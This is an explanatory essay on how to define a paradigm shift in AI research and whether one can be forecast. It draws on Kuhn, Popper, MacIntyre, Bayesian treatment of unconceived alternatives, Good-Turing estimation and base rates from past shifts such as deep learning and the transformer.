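# How likely is a paradigm shift in AI research, and why is it hard to forecast?

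## What counts as a paradigm shift in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have changed their basic methods several times since the 1950s. They first wrote rules by hand, later had programs find patterns in data, and since about 2012 have mostly trained neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. The best-known systems of the 2020s, such as ChatGPT, are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on a very large scale to predict text and then tune for use. Most of them use the transformer, a design from 2017.

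A paradigm in AI is the set of methods, model designs and standards of success that most researchers share at a given time. A paradigm shift replaces a central part of the paradigm, such as its architecture (the layout of the network) or its training method, with something that did not come from improving that part. The possibility of another shift matters for forecasting because most forecasts extend trends that the present approach has produced. Some researchers also doubt that this approach can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Estimating the probability of a shift requires agreement on what counts as one, and people who use the term have not agreed.

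### Kuhn's account, and where AI departs from it

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that a mature science spends most of its time in "normal science", when scientists take the leading theories, instruments and values of their field as given and solve puzzles within them, expecting each puzzle to have a solution. They model their work on exemplars, which are admired past solutions that show what a good answer looks like. At first, scientists ignore or explain away results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. When anomalies pile up and start to undermine everyday work, scientists lose confidence in their shared commitments, and Kuhn called this a crisis. A revolution follows if the community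 adopts a rival set of commitments.

He added that rival paradigms lack a common measure ("incommensurability"), partly because the standard for a good answer also changes. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's theory of gravity was poor because it described a force acting at a distance without giving a mechanism. Once Newton's theory had become the model to follow, nobody objected that Coulomb's law of electrical attraction lacked a mechanism too.

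AI is an odd candidate for Kuhn's scheme because observations of nature cannot refute a chess program as they can a scientific theory. Dhar (2023) applies the scheme to AI in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, but he also recalls Herbert Simon's view of the field as a "science of the artificial", an effort to build something rather than to describe the world as it is. In Dhar's history, practical bottlenecks take the place of anomalies. Engineers needed years to extract rules from human experts, and a generation later people still had to translate every scan or doctor's note into terms a learning program could use.

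Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, find that AI researchers behave much like Kuhn's scientists. Researchers commit to a "model-type", such as neural networks or decision trees, and look for solutions within it. When it fails, they may blame a shortage of data or computing power. They differ from Kuhn's scientists in that a model-type is not a theory, and its adherents do little theorising.

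Benchmarks are a larger departure from Kuhn's account. They are public tests that give competing programs comparable scores, and so provide the common measure that Kuhn said rivals would lack. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a benchmark's parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. DARPA, the US defence research agency and an early funder of AI, made benchmarking the norm, which helped move the field from hand-written symbols towards machine learning.

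The usual example comes from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep neural network (one with many layers) in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. In 2012 the only such entry, AlexNet, reached 16.4%, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept deep learning because of the stigma around it.

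Dotan and Milli doubt that the score alone could settle the matter. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins convinced far fewer people. ImageNet stood out for its size. Its 2010 edition had about 1.46 million images, compared with 19,737 in PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest. Accepting ImageNet as the decisive test meant accepting that researchers should measure progress where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep networks do best. *Position* (2026), which argues against judging research by leaderboards, adds that rankings often depend on the choice of test set and that random variation between training runs can exceed a reported gain.

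These are fair objections to treating the benchmark as a neutral standard, but Kuhn's account still does not fully apply. A ten-point gap is hard to attribute to noise, and the sceptics of 2012 already understood the benchmark that showed it. Benchmarks probably make shifts in AI faster and easier to date than the ones Kuhn studied, although a shift also changes which benchmarks count.

The turn to deep learning also lacks a clear crisis of the kind Kuhn described. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), mainstream machine learning largely failed to anticipate it. Researchers had discussed deep networks for decades but thought them impractical to run, until graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel, solved that problem. This doesn't fit Kuhn's account, in which anomalies cause a theory to collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion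 of Kuhn's critics includes a similar case from biology, where the discovery of DNA's structure transformed the field though no anomaly prompted it. An objection from another critic, Stephen Toulmin, is more troublesome for counting shifts in AI. He argued that revisions in science are far more common and less dramatic than Kuhn supposed, and that they also occur in ordinary science.

### The current paradigm, step by step

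*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes today's approach, which starts with pretraining. Developers train a large transformer network on a vast body of human-made text to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece that actually came next. For example, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, to lower the average penalty.

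The transformer's distinguishing feature is attention, which estimates how relevant each piece of the input is to every other piece. Dhar gives the example of a chicken that did not cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". The network has to connect "it" with the road in the first sentence and with the chicken in the second, which earlier approaches failed to do.

Pretraining produces a capable predictor of text that is awkward to use, so developers tune it. They train it on examples of instructions and good responses. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Genewein and colleagues report that in the past year these later stages have begun to use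 as much computation as pretraining, and even more. Developers then freeze the parameters, so the model that people use no longer learns from what it does.

Using more computation when the model runs improves the results further. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or generate many candidate answers and search among them. Both methods are called test-time scaling. The model can also look things up in a store of documents or use tools such as a code interpreter.

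### Evolutions and true shifts

Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that this recipe, as it stands, is not enough for human-level AGI. They divide possible remedies into evolutions of the paradigm and paradigm shifts. An evolution is a large improvement that a big research community is already pursuing within the current approach, at the scale of the leading models. Their examples include much longer working memory, continual learning (learning that continues after release) and training for decisions in interactive environments. A shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. Their candidates include analogue computing, networks whose units signal in spikes as brain cells do, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They expect shifts mainly when evolutions reach their limits, and they consider it nearly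 impossible to predict what such shifts would bring.

The distinction between evolutions and shifts is useful but imprecise. The report classifies ideas as evolutions based on who is working on them, and as shifts based on what they would replace. These two tests can conflict, and in the report they sometimes do. It lists explicit world models (internal simulations of how an environment responds to actions) as a possible shift, but robust internal world models as an evolution. It also lists Mamba as an evolution, even though that architecture doesn't use attention at all.

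If a large community is enough to make something an evolution, then no widely pursued idea can be a shift, and shifts are partly unpredictable by definition. The safer reading emphasizes the words "within the current approach", so a replacement for the transformer could still count as a shift even if a thousand people were working on it.

### The changes that people usually list

Dhar divides the history of AI into four paradigms, separated by three shifts. The first was expert systems, which lasted from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. They were the best-known form of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Mycin, for example, diagnosed blood diseases using if-then rules from specialists. Machine learning followed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, with algorithms that found the rules themselves in curated data. Deep learning then removed much of the curation,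 because deep networks work directly on images, sound and text. The fourth paradigm, which Dhar calls "General Intelligence", arrived with pretrained models such as GPT-3, which can be applied to tasks they weren't specifically trained for.

Scott Alexander takes a different approach in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists six landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs and arranges them as an evolutionary tree, in which two systems are closely related if they share a recent common ancestor.

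| Change | Approximate date | Dhar | Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | Not a separate paradigm | Landmark |
| Multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) | 1967 | Not a separate paradigm | Landmark |
| Expert systems | Late 1960s to late 1980s | Paradigm | Absent |
| Machine learning from curated data | Late 1980s and 1990s | Paradigm | Absent |
| Deep learning | About 2010 | Paradigm | Landmark |
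| Transformer and LLM | 2017 | The architecture behind the pretrained models | Landmark |
| General-purpose pretrained models | GPT-3 and its successors | Paradigm | Absent as a separate entry |
| Tuning on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | A detail of the pretrained models | Landmark |
| Reasoning models (chain of thought, test-time compute) | 2024 | Later than the paper | Landmark |

Deep learning is the only row that both Dhar and Alexander count separately. The transformer and GPT-3 arguably mark one change under two names, which would make a second match. The lists otherwise differ because they serve different purposes. Dhar's suits the question of how often the dominant approach gives way to another. Alexander's suits the question of how often somebody finds an ingredient that later proves essential, but it includes only the ingredients of the approach that won. It therefore omits expert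 systems, which dominated AI for two decades but did not lead to LLMs, and includes the multi-layer perceptron, although that changed very little about what most AI researchers did in 1967.

Even on a single list, the number of paradigm shifts depends on how large a change must be to qualify. Alexander's entries from 2010 to 2024 include one shift if only changes on the scale of deep learning qualify, two if the transformer is large enough, and four if every landmark counts. Any rate calculated from such a list therefore varies by a factor of four depending on the threshold, even before any disagreement about the future.

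Critics of LLMs also differ on how large a change would count as a paradigm shift. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both say that AI needs a new paradigm. On Alexander's reading, LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but will not be an LLM, while Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

### Three definitions

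A definition of a paradigm shift needs to specify what kind of change counts, as well as how large it must be. One can define a shift by what researchers replace, by how much AI systems' capabilities change, or by how researchers behave.

Under the replacement definition, a paradigm shift occurs when a central component is replaced by one from a different line of work. Anyone with a technical description of the systems can check this, which is a considerable advantage. But it is hard to say which components are central. Dotan and Milli mention the change in neural networks from older mathematical functions (the sigmoid and tanh) to a simpler one called ReLU. Many researchers regard this change as essential to the revival of deep learning, but it replaced such a small part of the network that hardly anyone would call it a new paradigm.

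Under the capability definition, a paradigm shift has happened when systems become able to do much more, much faster, than the earlier trend implied. Policymakers and investors mostly care about this kind of change, and people can apply the definition without taking a view on what goes on inside a model. But capability can jump for reasons other than a paradigm shift, or climb steeply without any single cause. The computing power needed for a given result has fallen roughly threefold a year for a decade, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A real shift can also make some results worse at first. Dhar points out that the Copernican system initially failed to explain some planetary movements that the old astronomy could explain.

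The behavioural definition, which is the closest to Kuhn's, is based on what most researchers work on, where they publish and what they accept as success. Deep learning meets it easily. Its leaders founded their own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, in 2013. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work by Koch and Peterson, who observe that several rival methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning better than its competitors.

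A shift in research behaviour can have different dates for different groups, however, because AI has seldom been one community. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook history of machine learning, recounts that machine-learning researchers formed a separate group from 1981, while work on neural networks went on largely outside AI. The senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember statistical models replacing rules in their field, with benchmarks rising in the late 1990s and early 2000s, some years after the start of Dhar's machine-learning era.

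Deep learning passes on all three definitions, which may be why nobody disputes it. More recent developments split them.

### Three hard cases

Reasoning models are LLMs that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They are not a paradigm shift under the replacement definition, because they keep the transformer, pretraining and frozen parameters, and add a training stage and more computation at the time of use. They have a good claim under the capability definition, since test-time scaling improves results without a larger model, but that claim depends on whether the trend really changed around 2024. The evidence from behaviour is mixed. Developers moved much of their computation into reinforcement learning, but no rival school lost its followers, and researchers could keep working with much the same models.

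This verdict could change gradually. If reinforcement learning keeps growing until predicting human text is only a brief first stage of training, or is dropped, the result will be something Genewein and colleagues list as a possible true shift. Their description of "the current paradigm" also already includes test-time scaling, which a 2021 description would probably have left out. If researchers redefine the paradigm to include each new success, no success can count as a shift, so a forecast has to refer to the paradigm as it stood on a stated date.

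Hybrids of transformers and state-space models are a borderline case. A state-space model reads a sequence in order and updates a fixed-size summary at every step, while attention compares every piece of the input with every other. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly doubles the work for a state-space model but quadruples the comparisons for attention. State-space layers did not grow out of improving attention, so a model made only of them would have replaced a central part of the paradigm. A hybrid combines both kinds of layer and so replaces only some of that part. The definition sets no threshold for how much must be replaced, so a model that kept attention in one layer out of eight (an illustrative ratio) could reasonably be classified either way.

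Hybrids hardly count as a paradigm shift so far under the other two definitions. The main gain Genewein and colleagues hope for from architectures such as Mamba is the ability to handle arbitrarily long inputs, which is valuable but may not produce a general jump in capability. A team that adopts a hybrid can also keep its data, prediction objective, tuning methods and benchmarks. A shift in architecture could therefore happen while most users and many researchers noticed only lower costs.

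Continual learning is the hardest of the three to classify, because the term covers several things. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use it broadly, to include a system that stores notes and documents and consults them later, with no change to its parameters. That adds to the current paradigm. In a narrower sense, the parameters keep changing after release, without the new learning erasing the old. This would replace part of the current paradigm even if the updates used ordinary training methods, because Genewein and colleagues include frozen parameters in their description of it. They nevertheless class continual learning as an evolution, because so many people are working on it within the current approach. A system that learned by an entirely new rule would be a shift on their account too.

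Its effect on capability could be large, since the ability to learn on the job is among the ingredients they think AGI still lacks. Less obviously, it could change how researchers evaluate models. Developers now train a model on one portion of the data, test it on another, and publish a benchmark score, which describes a fixed model. If every copy of a model changes with use, the score describes only the tested copy on the day of the test. Researchers would need to measure how fast and how safely a system learns, and systems that lead on today's tests might not lead on those. A change that the DeepMind report classifies as evolution could therefore alter the field's standards of success more than a new architecture would.

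## Can anyone forecast an idea that nobody has had yet?

Most descriptions of a future paradigm shift involve a discovery that nobody has made yet. Long before AI forecasters faced the question, philosophers debated whether anyone can foresee such discoveries, and some concluded that it is impossible in principle. If they are right, an estimate such as "a 30% chance by 2035" has no basis.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

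The best-known argument comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science. He argued against historicism, his name for theories that claim to find the laws of history and so predict its course. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a fruitless method. But in his 1957 preface, he claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

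Popper's refutation of historicism starts from the premise that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history. He adds that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that a theoretical history modelled on physics is impossible. Readers have disagreed about whom this refutes. Herbert Marcuse, in his 1959 review *Historical Laws*, thought Popper had defined historicism selectively in order to link it with totalitarianism. But the argument does not depend on who counts as a historicist. Its key step, according to a writer for Mises Wire, is the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

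Popper defended that claim in two ways. He first argued from common sense that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted it was not a proof. His proof concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict its own results for next year using scientific methods. It can get those results only by doing next year's work, and by the time it has finished, they are no longer in the future. Popper extended this to a society of predictors that share their results. An outsider who foresaw a discovery and told the others would have made the discovery early.

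Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and spokes, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody else will. MacIntyre calls this kind of discovery "radical conceptual innovation". It is one of four sources of unpredictability that he finds in human affairs, as *Secular Stories Part 3* in The North American Anglican explains. The other three are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions, that social life resembles a game between players, and that small accidents can have large effects. These matter for AI too, since even a fully described idea may succeed or fail because of a manager's decision or a guess about what a rival laboratory is doing.

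The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* reaches a similar conclusion without a philosophical argument. Genewein and colleagues write that predicting the conceptual and technological changes that "true" paradigm shifts would bring, or their impacts, is "near impossible". They nevertheless warn against dismissing shifts for that reason, and they list what can be anticipated about them as an open research question. They also come close to MacIntyre's point when they discuss what superintelligent systems could do. Many problems are too hard to solve exactly but may have good approximate solutions. For many of these, they suggest, the only way to learn how good an approximation is and how much computation it needs may be to find it and run it, in which case predicting the solution would take as much work as finding it.

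MacIntyre's wheel argument fully applies only to the most radical kind of new idea. Genewein and colleagues borrow a scale from the creativity researcher Margaret Boden, in which people can combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, find something new within an existing framework, such as a surprising move in Go, or create an entirely new way of thinking, as the founders of quantum theory did. The history of AI offers few clear examples of this last kind. Researchers had discussed deep networks for decades before 2012, and translation software already used attention before the transformer's designers built a whole network around it. A forecaster in 2005 could have described deep learning without inventing anything. The hard part was knowing that this known candidate would win, which is an ordinary kind of uncertainty.

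### Forecasting that an idea will arrive

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments rule out forecasting the content of a radically new idea, but we can still estimate the chance that one will arrive by a given date. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a better way to move heavy stones than dragging them. His companion could have checked that prediction without having heard of an axle. Similarly, a patent office can plan for next year's applications without knowing what anyone will invent.

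The replacement definition of a paradigm shift makes this kind of forecast easier because it specifies the component that researchers replace. A forecaster doesn't need to know what will replace attention to predict that leading systems will stop using it.

Popper could accept much of this. He wrote in the same preface that his argument ruled out social predictions only if they concerned historical developments, and only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences those developments. MacIntyre once took a stricter view, holding in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that the subject matter of the social sciences lacks the predictability that scientific explanation needs. Morrison (1972) rejected this position in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, pointing out that it would rule out all scientific prediction of social events. In *After Virtue*,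 MacIntyre accepted that people can make modest predictions. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, lists statistical regularities, including some that nobody can explain, among the things he thought make life predictable. A forecast of arrival needs only a regularity of this kind.

Genewein and colleagues make such a forecast themselves when they project the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly rates. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Extending the algorithmic rate for another decade means forecasting the combined effect of ideas that nobody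 has had yet.

Forecasting algorithmic progress is easier than it sounds, because most of the ideas behind it are small and there are many of them. Suppose a field produces an average of 100 independent improvements a year. The total will usually fall between about 80 and 120. Now suppose a paradigm shift occurs on average once a decade. One decade might have none and the next might have three, even if the underlying rate stays the same. Forecasting a paradigm shift is therefore possible in the same sense as forecasting algorithmic progress, but much less precise.

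Popper also objected to forecasts of this kind. He argued that a trend, unlike a law, continues only as long as the conditions behind it do. A population may grow for centuries and then stop within a decade. In AI, the flow of new ideas depends on money, people and how much remains to be discovered, and a new discovery can change all three. Forecasters can still give probabilities, but they have good reason to make the range wide.

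Charles Taylor, another philosopher, raised a different difficulty in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972). He agreed with much of MacIntyre's case but thought it could do without the appeal to unpredictability. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help to make those events what they are. Under the behavioural definition, a paradigm shift in AI is such an event, because whether it has happened depends partly on what researchers come to regard as normal work in their field. A forecast for 2035 is therefore partly a forecast of how researchers will see themselves then. Defining a shift as the replacement of a technical component avoids most of this problem but may miss the change that Kuhn cared about.

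### What is lost without the content

The probability that a paradigm shift will happen leaves out most of what people want to know about it. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 20 years without a shift, and gives a 30% chance to a shift in the near future. If the shift would reduce the wait to five years, the average wait is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5, or 15.5 years. If it would only make AI cheaper to run, the average stays at 20. Raising the probability of a shift from 30% to 40% would lower the average by at most another year and a half. This forecaster would learn more by finding out what the shift would do than by refining the probability that it will happen.

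The possible effects also call for different preparations. Genewein and colleagues speculate that shifts could greatly reduce the data or energy AI needs, or overcome basic limits on what current architectures can compute. A move to brain-like spiking networks on specialised hardware could make much of today's equipment obsolete. Pretraining by reinforcement learning might run on the same chips but need far less human text. Someone deciding whether to build a power station would learn little from a forecast of a 30% chance of a shift unless they also knew whether the new systems would use more or less electricity.

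Some statements hold for any method, including methods nobody has thought of, so Genewein and colleagues recommend studying the theoretical limits of intelligence without assuming a particular paradigm. For example, even a superintelligent system could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search through too many possible games. But they acknowledge that such limits may matter little in practice, since programs already play chess extremely well using approximations. Forecasters can learn very little about the next step from a theoretical limit far above present performance.

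The "arrival" of an idea can also mean either when somebody first has it or when most researchers adopt it. For deep networks, forecasts of these two dates could have differed by decades. The adoption date is usually more important, and it is also easier to forecast, because many of the ideas researchers might adopt within ten years have probably been published already.

### Would a laboratory already be working on it?

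Another argument against forecasting shifts is economic. AI laboratories compete hard, and an approach that could overtake large language models would be worth a fortune, so any laboratory that could identify one would already be working on it. If no laboratory has invested heavily in an approach, the argument goes, nobody has good reason to believe in it, and outside forecasters are unlikely to know better. Economists reason similarly about share prices. If everyone knew that a share would rise tomorrow, people would buy it today and the price would already have risen.

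The argument is a useful check on confident outsiders, but it assumes that a laboratory will fund any approach that might win, and a laboratory won't do that if testing costs too much. Suppose there are ten unexplored approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of success. Testing one at full scale costs $2 billion, and a success would earn the laboratory $20 billion. The expected return on each attempt is $1 billion, half its cost, so a sensible laboratory funds none of them. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten would work is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In this case, the lack of investment is only weak evidence that no better approach exists.

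Risk makes laboratories even more cautious. A company that already sells LLMs has customers, software and staff built around them, and it could lose its position if it tries something else and fails. If it succeeds, it may not be able to keep the rewards. Google researchers published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI used it in the models that led to ChatGPT. If rivals can copy a discovery within months, a company may do better to wait for somebody else to pay for the search.

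The incentive argument's weakest point is probably its assumption that laboratories share one well-informed opinion. Experts differ about which approach will win, and some may be right without being able to convince the people who control the money. In 2010, someone could have argued that if deep networks were the best way to recognise images, serious competitors would already be using them. Nobody entered one at ImageNet in that year or the next, yet a few research groups had identified the winning approach and were working on it. The argument was therefore wrong about the main contest, and held only in the weak sense that someone had already started work on the best approach.

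Even this weak version suggests that the next shift may begin with an approach that a small group is already pursuing, whereas the wheel argument concerns ideas that nobody can yet describe. A forecaster therefore has to allow for both neglected ideas and unknown ones, and the unknown ones are much harder to include in a calculation.

### Evidence for "something else"

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising probabilities. A forecaster lists the possibilities and gives each one a starting probability. When new evidence comes in, the forecaster multiplies each probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the possibility were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This works only if every possibility implies a likelihood for the evidence.

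The catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something not on the list, does not meet this requirement. Its likelihood is an average over all the unlisted possibilities, weighted by how probable each is, and nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the possibilities are.

An illustrative example shows how much this matters. A forecaster considers what AI will look like in 2035:

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of a slowdown if true |
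|---|---|---|
| Today's approach still dominates | 60% | 20% |
| A known rival has replaced it | 20% | 50% |
| Something unlisted has replaced it | 20% | Unknown |

Progress then slows for a year. If a slowdown had a 10% chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability falls from 20% to about 8%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability rises to 45%. The same evidence can count for or against an unknown replacement, depending on a number that the forecaster has to make up. The comparison between the two named possibilities doesn't depend on that number. Today's approach began three times as likely as the known rival and ends 1.2 times as likely in both cases.

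The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony built on this contrast in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. He wanted every seriously proposed hypothesis to start with enough probability to have a chance of being accepted. He recommended judging the proposed hypotheses against one another and not assigning the catch-all a definite probability. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a related approach in *New Theory About Old Evidence* (2016). One version keeps the catch-all in the equations as an unknown quantity, so scientists can still calculate how the named theories compare.

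These policies are sensible for scientists choosing between theories, who may only need to compare them. They are less useful for forecasting a paradigm shift, because leaving the catch-all's probability blank omits a large part of the answer.

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher of physics John Earman considered taking each new theory's starting probability out of the catch-all, which he called shaving off. The catch-all then shrinks with every new theory. If it begins at 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first receives 10%, the second 5% and the sixth about 0.3%. Later theories would need much stronger evidence than earlier ones merely because people thought of them later. Earman concluded that when someone proposes a new theory, scientists have to assign initial probabilities again with that theory included. This keeps the catch-all from automatically shrinking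 each time, but it gives no rule for how large the catch-all should be.

Evidence can still change the probability of the catch-all. Suppose something happens that was unlikely under every named possibility. In the table's example, say it had a 1% chance if today's approach dominates and a 2% chance if a known rival has replaced it. The catch-all then gains probability if the event was more than 1.25% likely under it. If the event was 5% likely under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises from 20% to 50%. A forecaster can often defend a rough lower limit on that likelihood without knowing what the unlisted possibility is. Big surprises therefore count in favour of "something else", while everyday evidence, such as a somewhat disappointing new model, mostly does not.

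### How often do scientists miss the alternative?

We may learn more about the catch-all from the history of science than from current evidence. The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford makes this case in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives.

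Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that particles from all over the body gathered in the reproductive organs, so that a parent's features directly produced the child's. On Stanford's account, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, at least in fundamental theory. A forecaster who accepts this should assign substantial probability to possibilities that aren't on their list.

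One reply is that modern science searches far more thoroughly. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011) that scientific activity has grown exponentially, so most of the scientific work ever done is recent. Examples from the nineteenth century would then be weak evidence about theories that have survived this much larger effort. Stanford answered in *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (2015) that the organisation of science has changed as well as its size. Peer review and competition for grants reward safe projects, so a larger community may explore a narrower range of ideas.

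Both points apply to AI. The field has more researchers than ever, and a large share of them work on closely related models. But a theory of heredity, one of Stanford's examples, has to be false for its successor to be true, whereas a transformer can work well and still be replaced by something cheaper or more capable. The big surprise of 2012 was also an old idea that most experts had dismissed, which suggests that AI forecasters should worry at least as much about underrating known alternatives as about failing to imagine new ones.

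### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Economists have studied how people should revise their probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. The best-known proposal is "reverse Bayesianism", from Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's 2013 paper of that name. When people rule out a possibility, ordinary Bayesian revision redistributes its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Reverse Bayesianism takes the probability for a new possibility from the existing ones, also in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same.

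Suppose a forecaster gives today's approach a 60% chance of dominating in 2035 and state-space models a 40% chance. When somebody invents a new architecture, the forecaster gives it 20%. Under reverse Bayesianism, today's approach falls to 48% and state-space models to 32%, which keeps the ratio at three to two. The 20% does not have to come from a reserve that the forecaster set aside earlier, so late ideas are not at the disadvantage that worried Earman. But the rule provides no basis for choosing 20% over 2%.

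In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object to the fixed ratios. They describe someone whose partner claims to be working late. The person then sees the partner going into a close friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. This offers another explanation for the suspicious behaviour, so it should change the ratio between the old possibilities, making an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

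The same thing can easily happen in AI. Suppose that the new architecture handles long texts with as little compute as a state-space model and is easier to train. It competes with state-space models for the role that made them attractive, so their probability should fall more than proportionally. Karni and Vierø derive their rule from the assumption that a discovery does not change how willing a person is to bet on one old possibility over another. That is reasonable when the discovery doesn't affect the relative merits of the old possibilities, but inventions in AI often do.

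Reverse Bayesianism also applies only after the discovery, while a forecast needs a probability beforehand. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) addresses this by describing people who know they may be missing something and assign a probability to finding it. In their theory, this probability is coherent and can be inferred from a person's choices, but its size remains a personal judgement.

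### Counting kinds already seen

Statisticians do have a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new without describing it. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. To estimate the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind, divide the number of kinds seen exactly once, N1, by the total number of cases, N:

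P(next case is a new kind) ≈ N1 / N

If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and ten of the species appear only once, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 10/100, or 10%. This works because any of the 100 could have been caught last, and for exactly ten of them, the species would not have appeared among the other 99.

The mathematics supports this reasoning. Let p be the chance that any one case belongs to a particular kind. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once in N independent cases is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N leaves p × (1 − p)^(N−1), the chance that the kind is absent from the first N − 1 cases and appears in the next. The sum over all kinds is the average chance of a surprise after N − 1 cases. The estimate is therefore right on average for a sample of N − 1 cases rather than N, a difference that hardly matters with 100 butterflies.

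It matters more with paradigm shifts. Scott Alexander's list has six landmarks: neural networks, the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning, the transformer, tuning on human feedback and reasoning models. If each is its own kind, each kind appears once, so the estimated chance that the next shift will be of a new kind is 6/6, or 100%.

Six cases are too few to support that certainty. The first case automatically counts as a new kind, so only the other five are informative. If the chance of a new kind were 80% each time, all five would still be new kinds about 33% of the time. If it were 60%, this would happen about 8% of the time.

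The result also depends on how the forecaster groups the cases. If the first four landmarks are grouped as network designs, while human feedback and reasoning remain separate kinds, two kinds appear only once and the estimate falls to 2/6, or 33%. If human feedback and reasoning are also grouped together, as ways of improving a pretrained model, no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero. All three classifications are defensible, and their estimates span nearly the whole range from impossible to certain.

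A larger sample would reduce the random error, but classifying the inventions would still be difficult. Naturalists can catch the same species many times, but the transformer can only be invented once. If every invention counts as its own kind, every kind appears once, and the formula gives 100% however long the list is. Even a good estimate would give only the chance that the next shift is of a new kind. The formula doesn't include the time between shifts, so the result could be 100% whether the next one was two years away or fifty.

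## What rate do past shifts suggest?

Forecasters can use the dates of past shifts to estimate the probability of the next one, even if nobody knows what it will be. Scott Alexander made such an estimate on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, in reply to people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was then nine years old, so he put the median wait for an equally large advance at nine more years, with a 25% chance that it would come within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his median was sixteen years, with a 25% chance within about five. People who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI also think it will take roughly three to five years. Alexander concluded that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to stop worrying about AGI.

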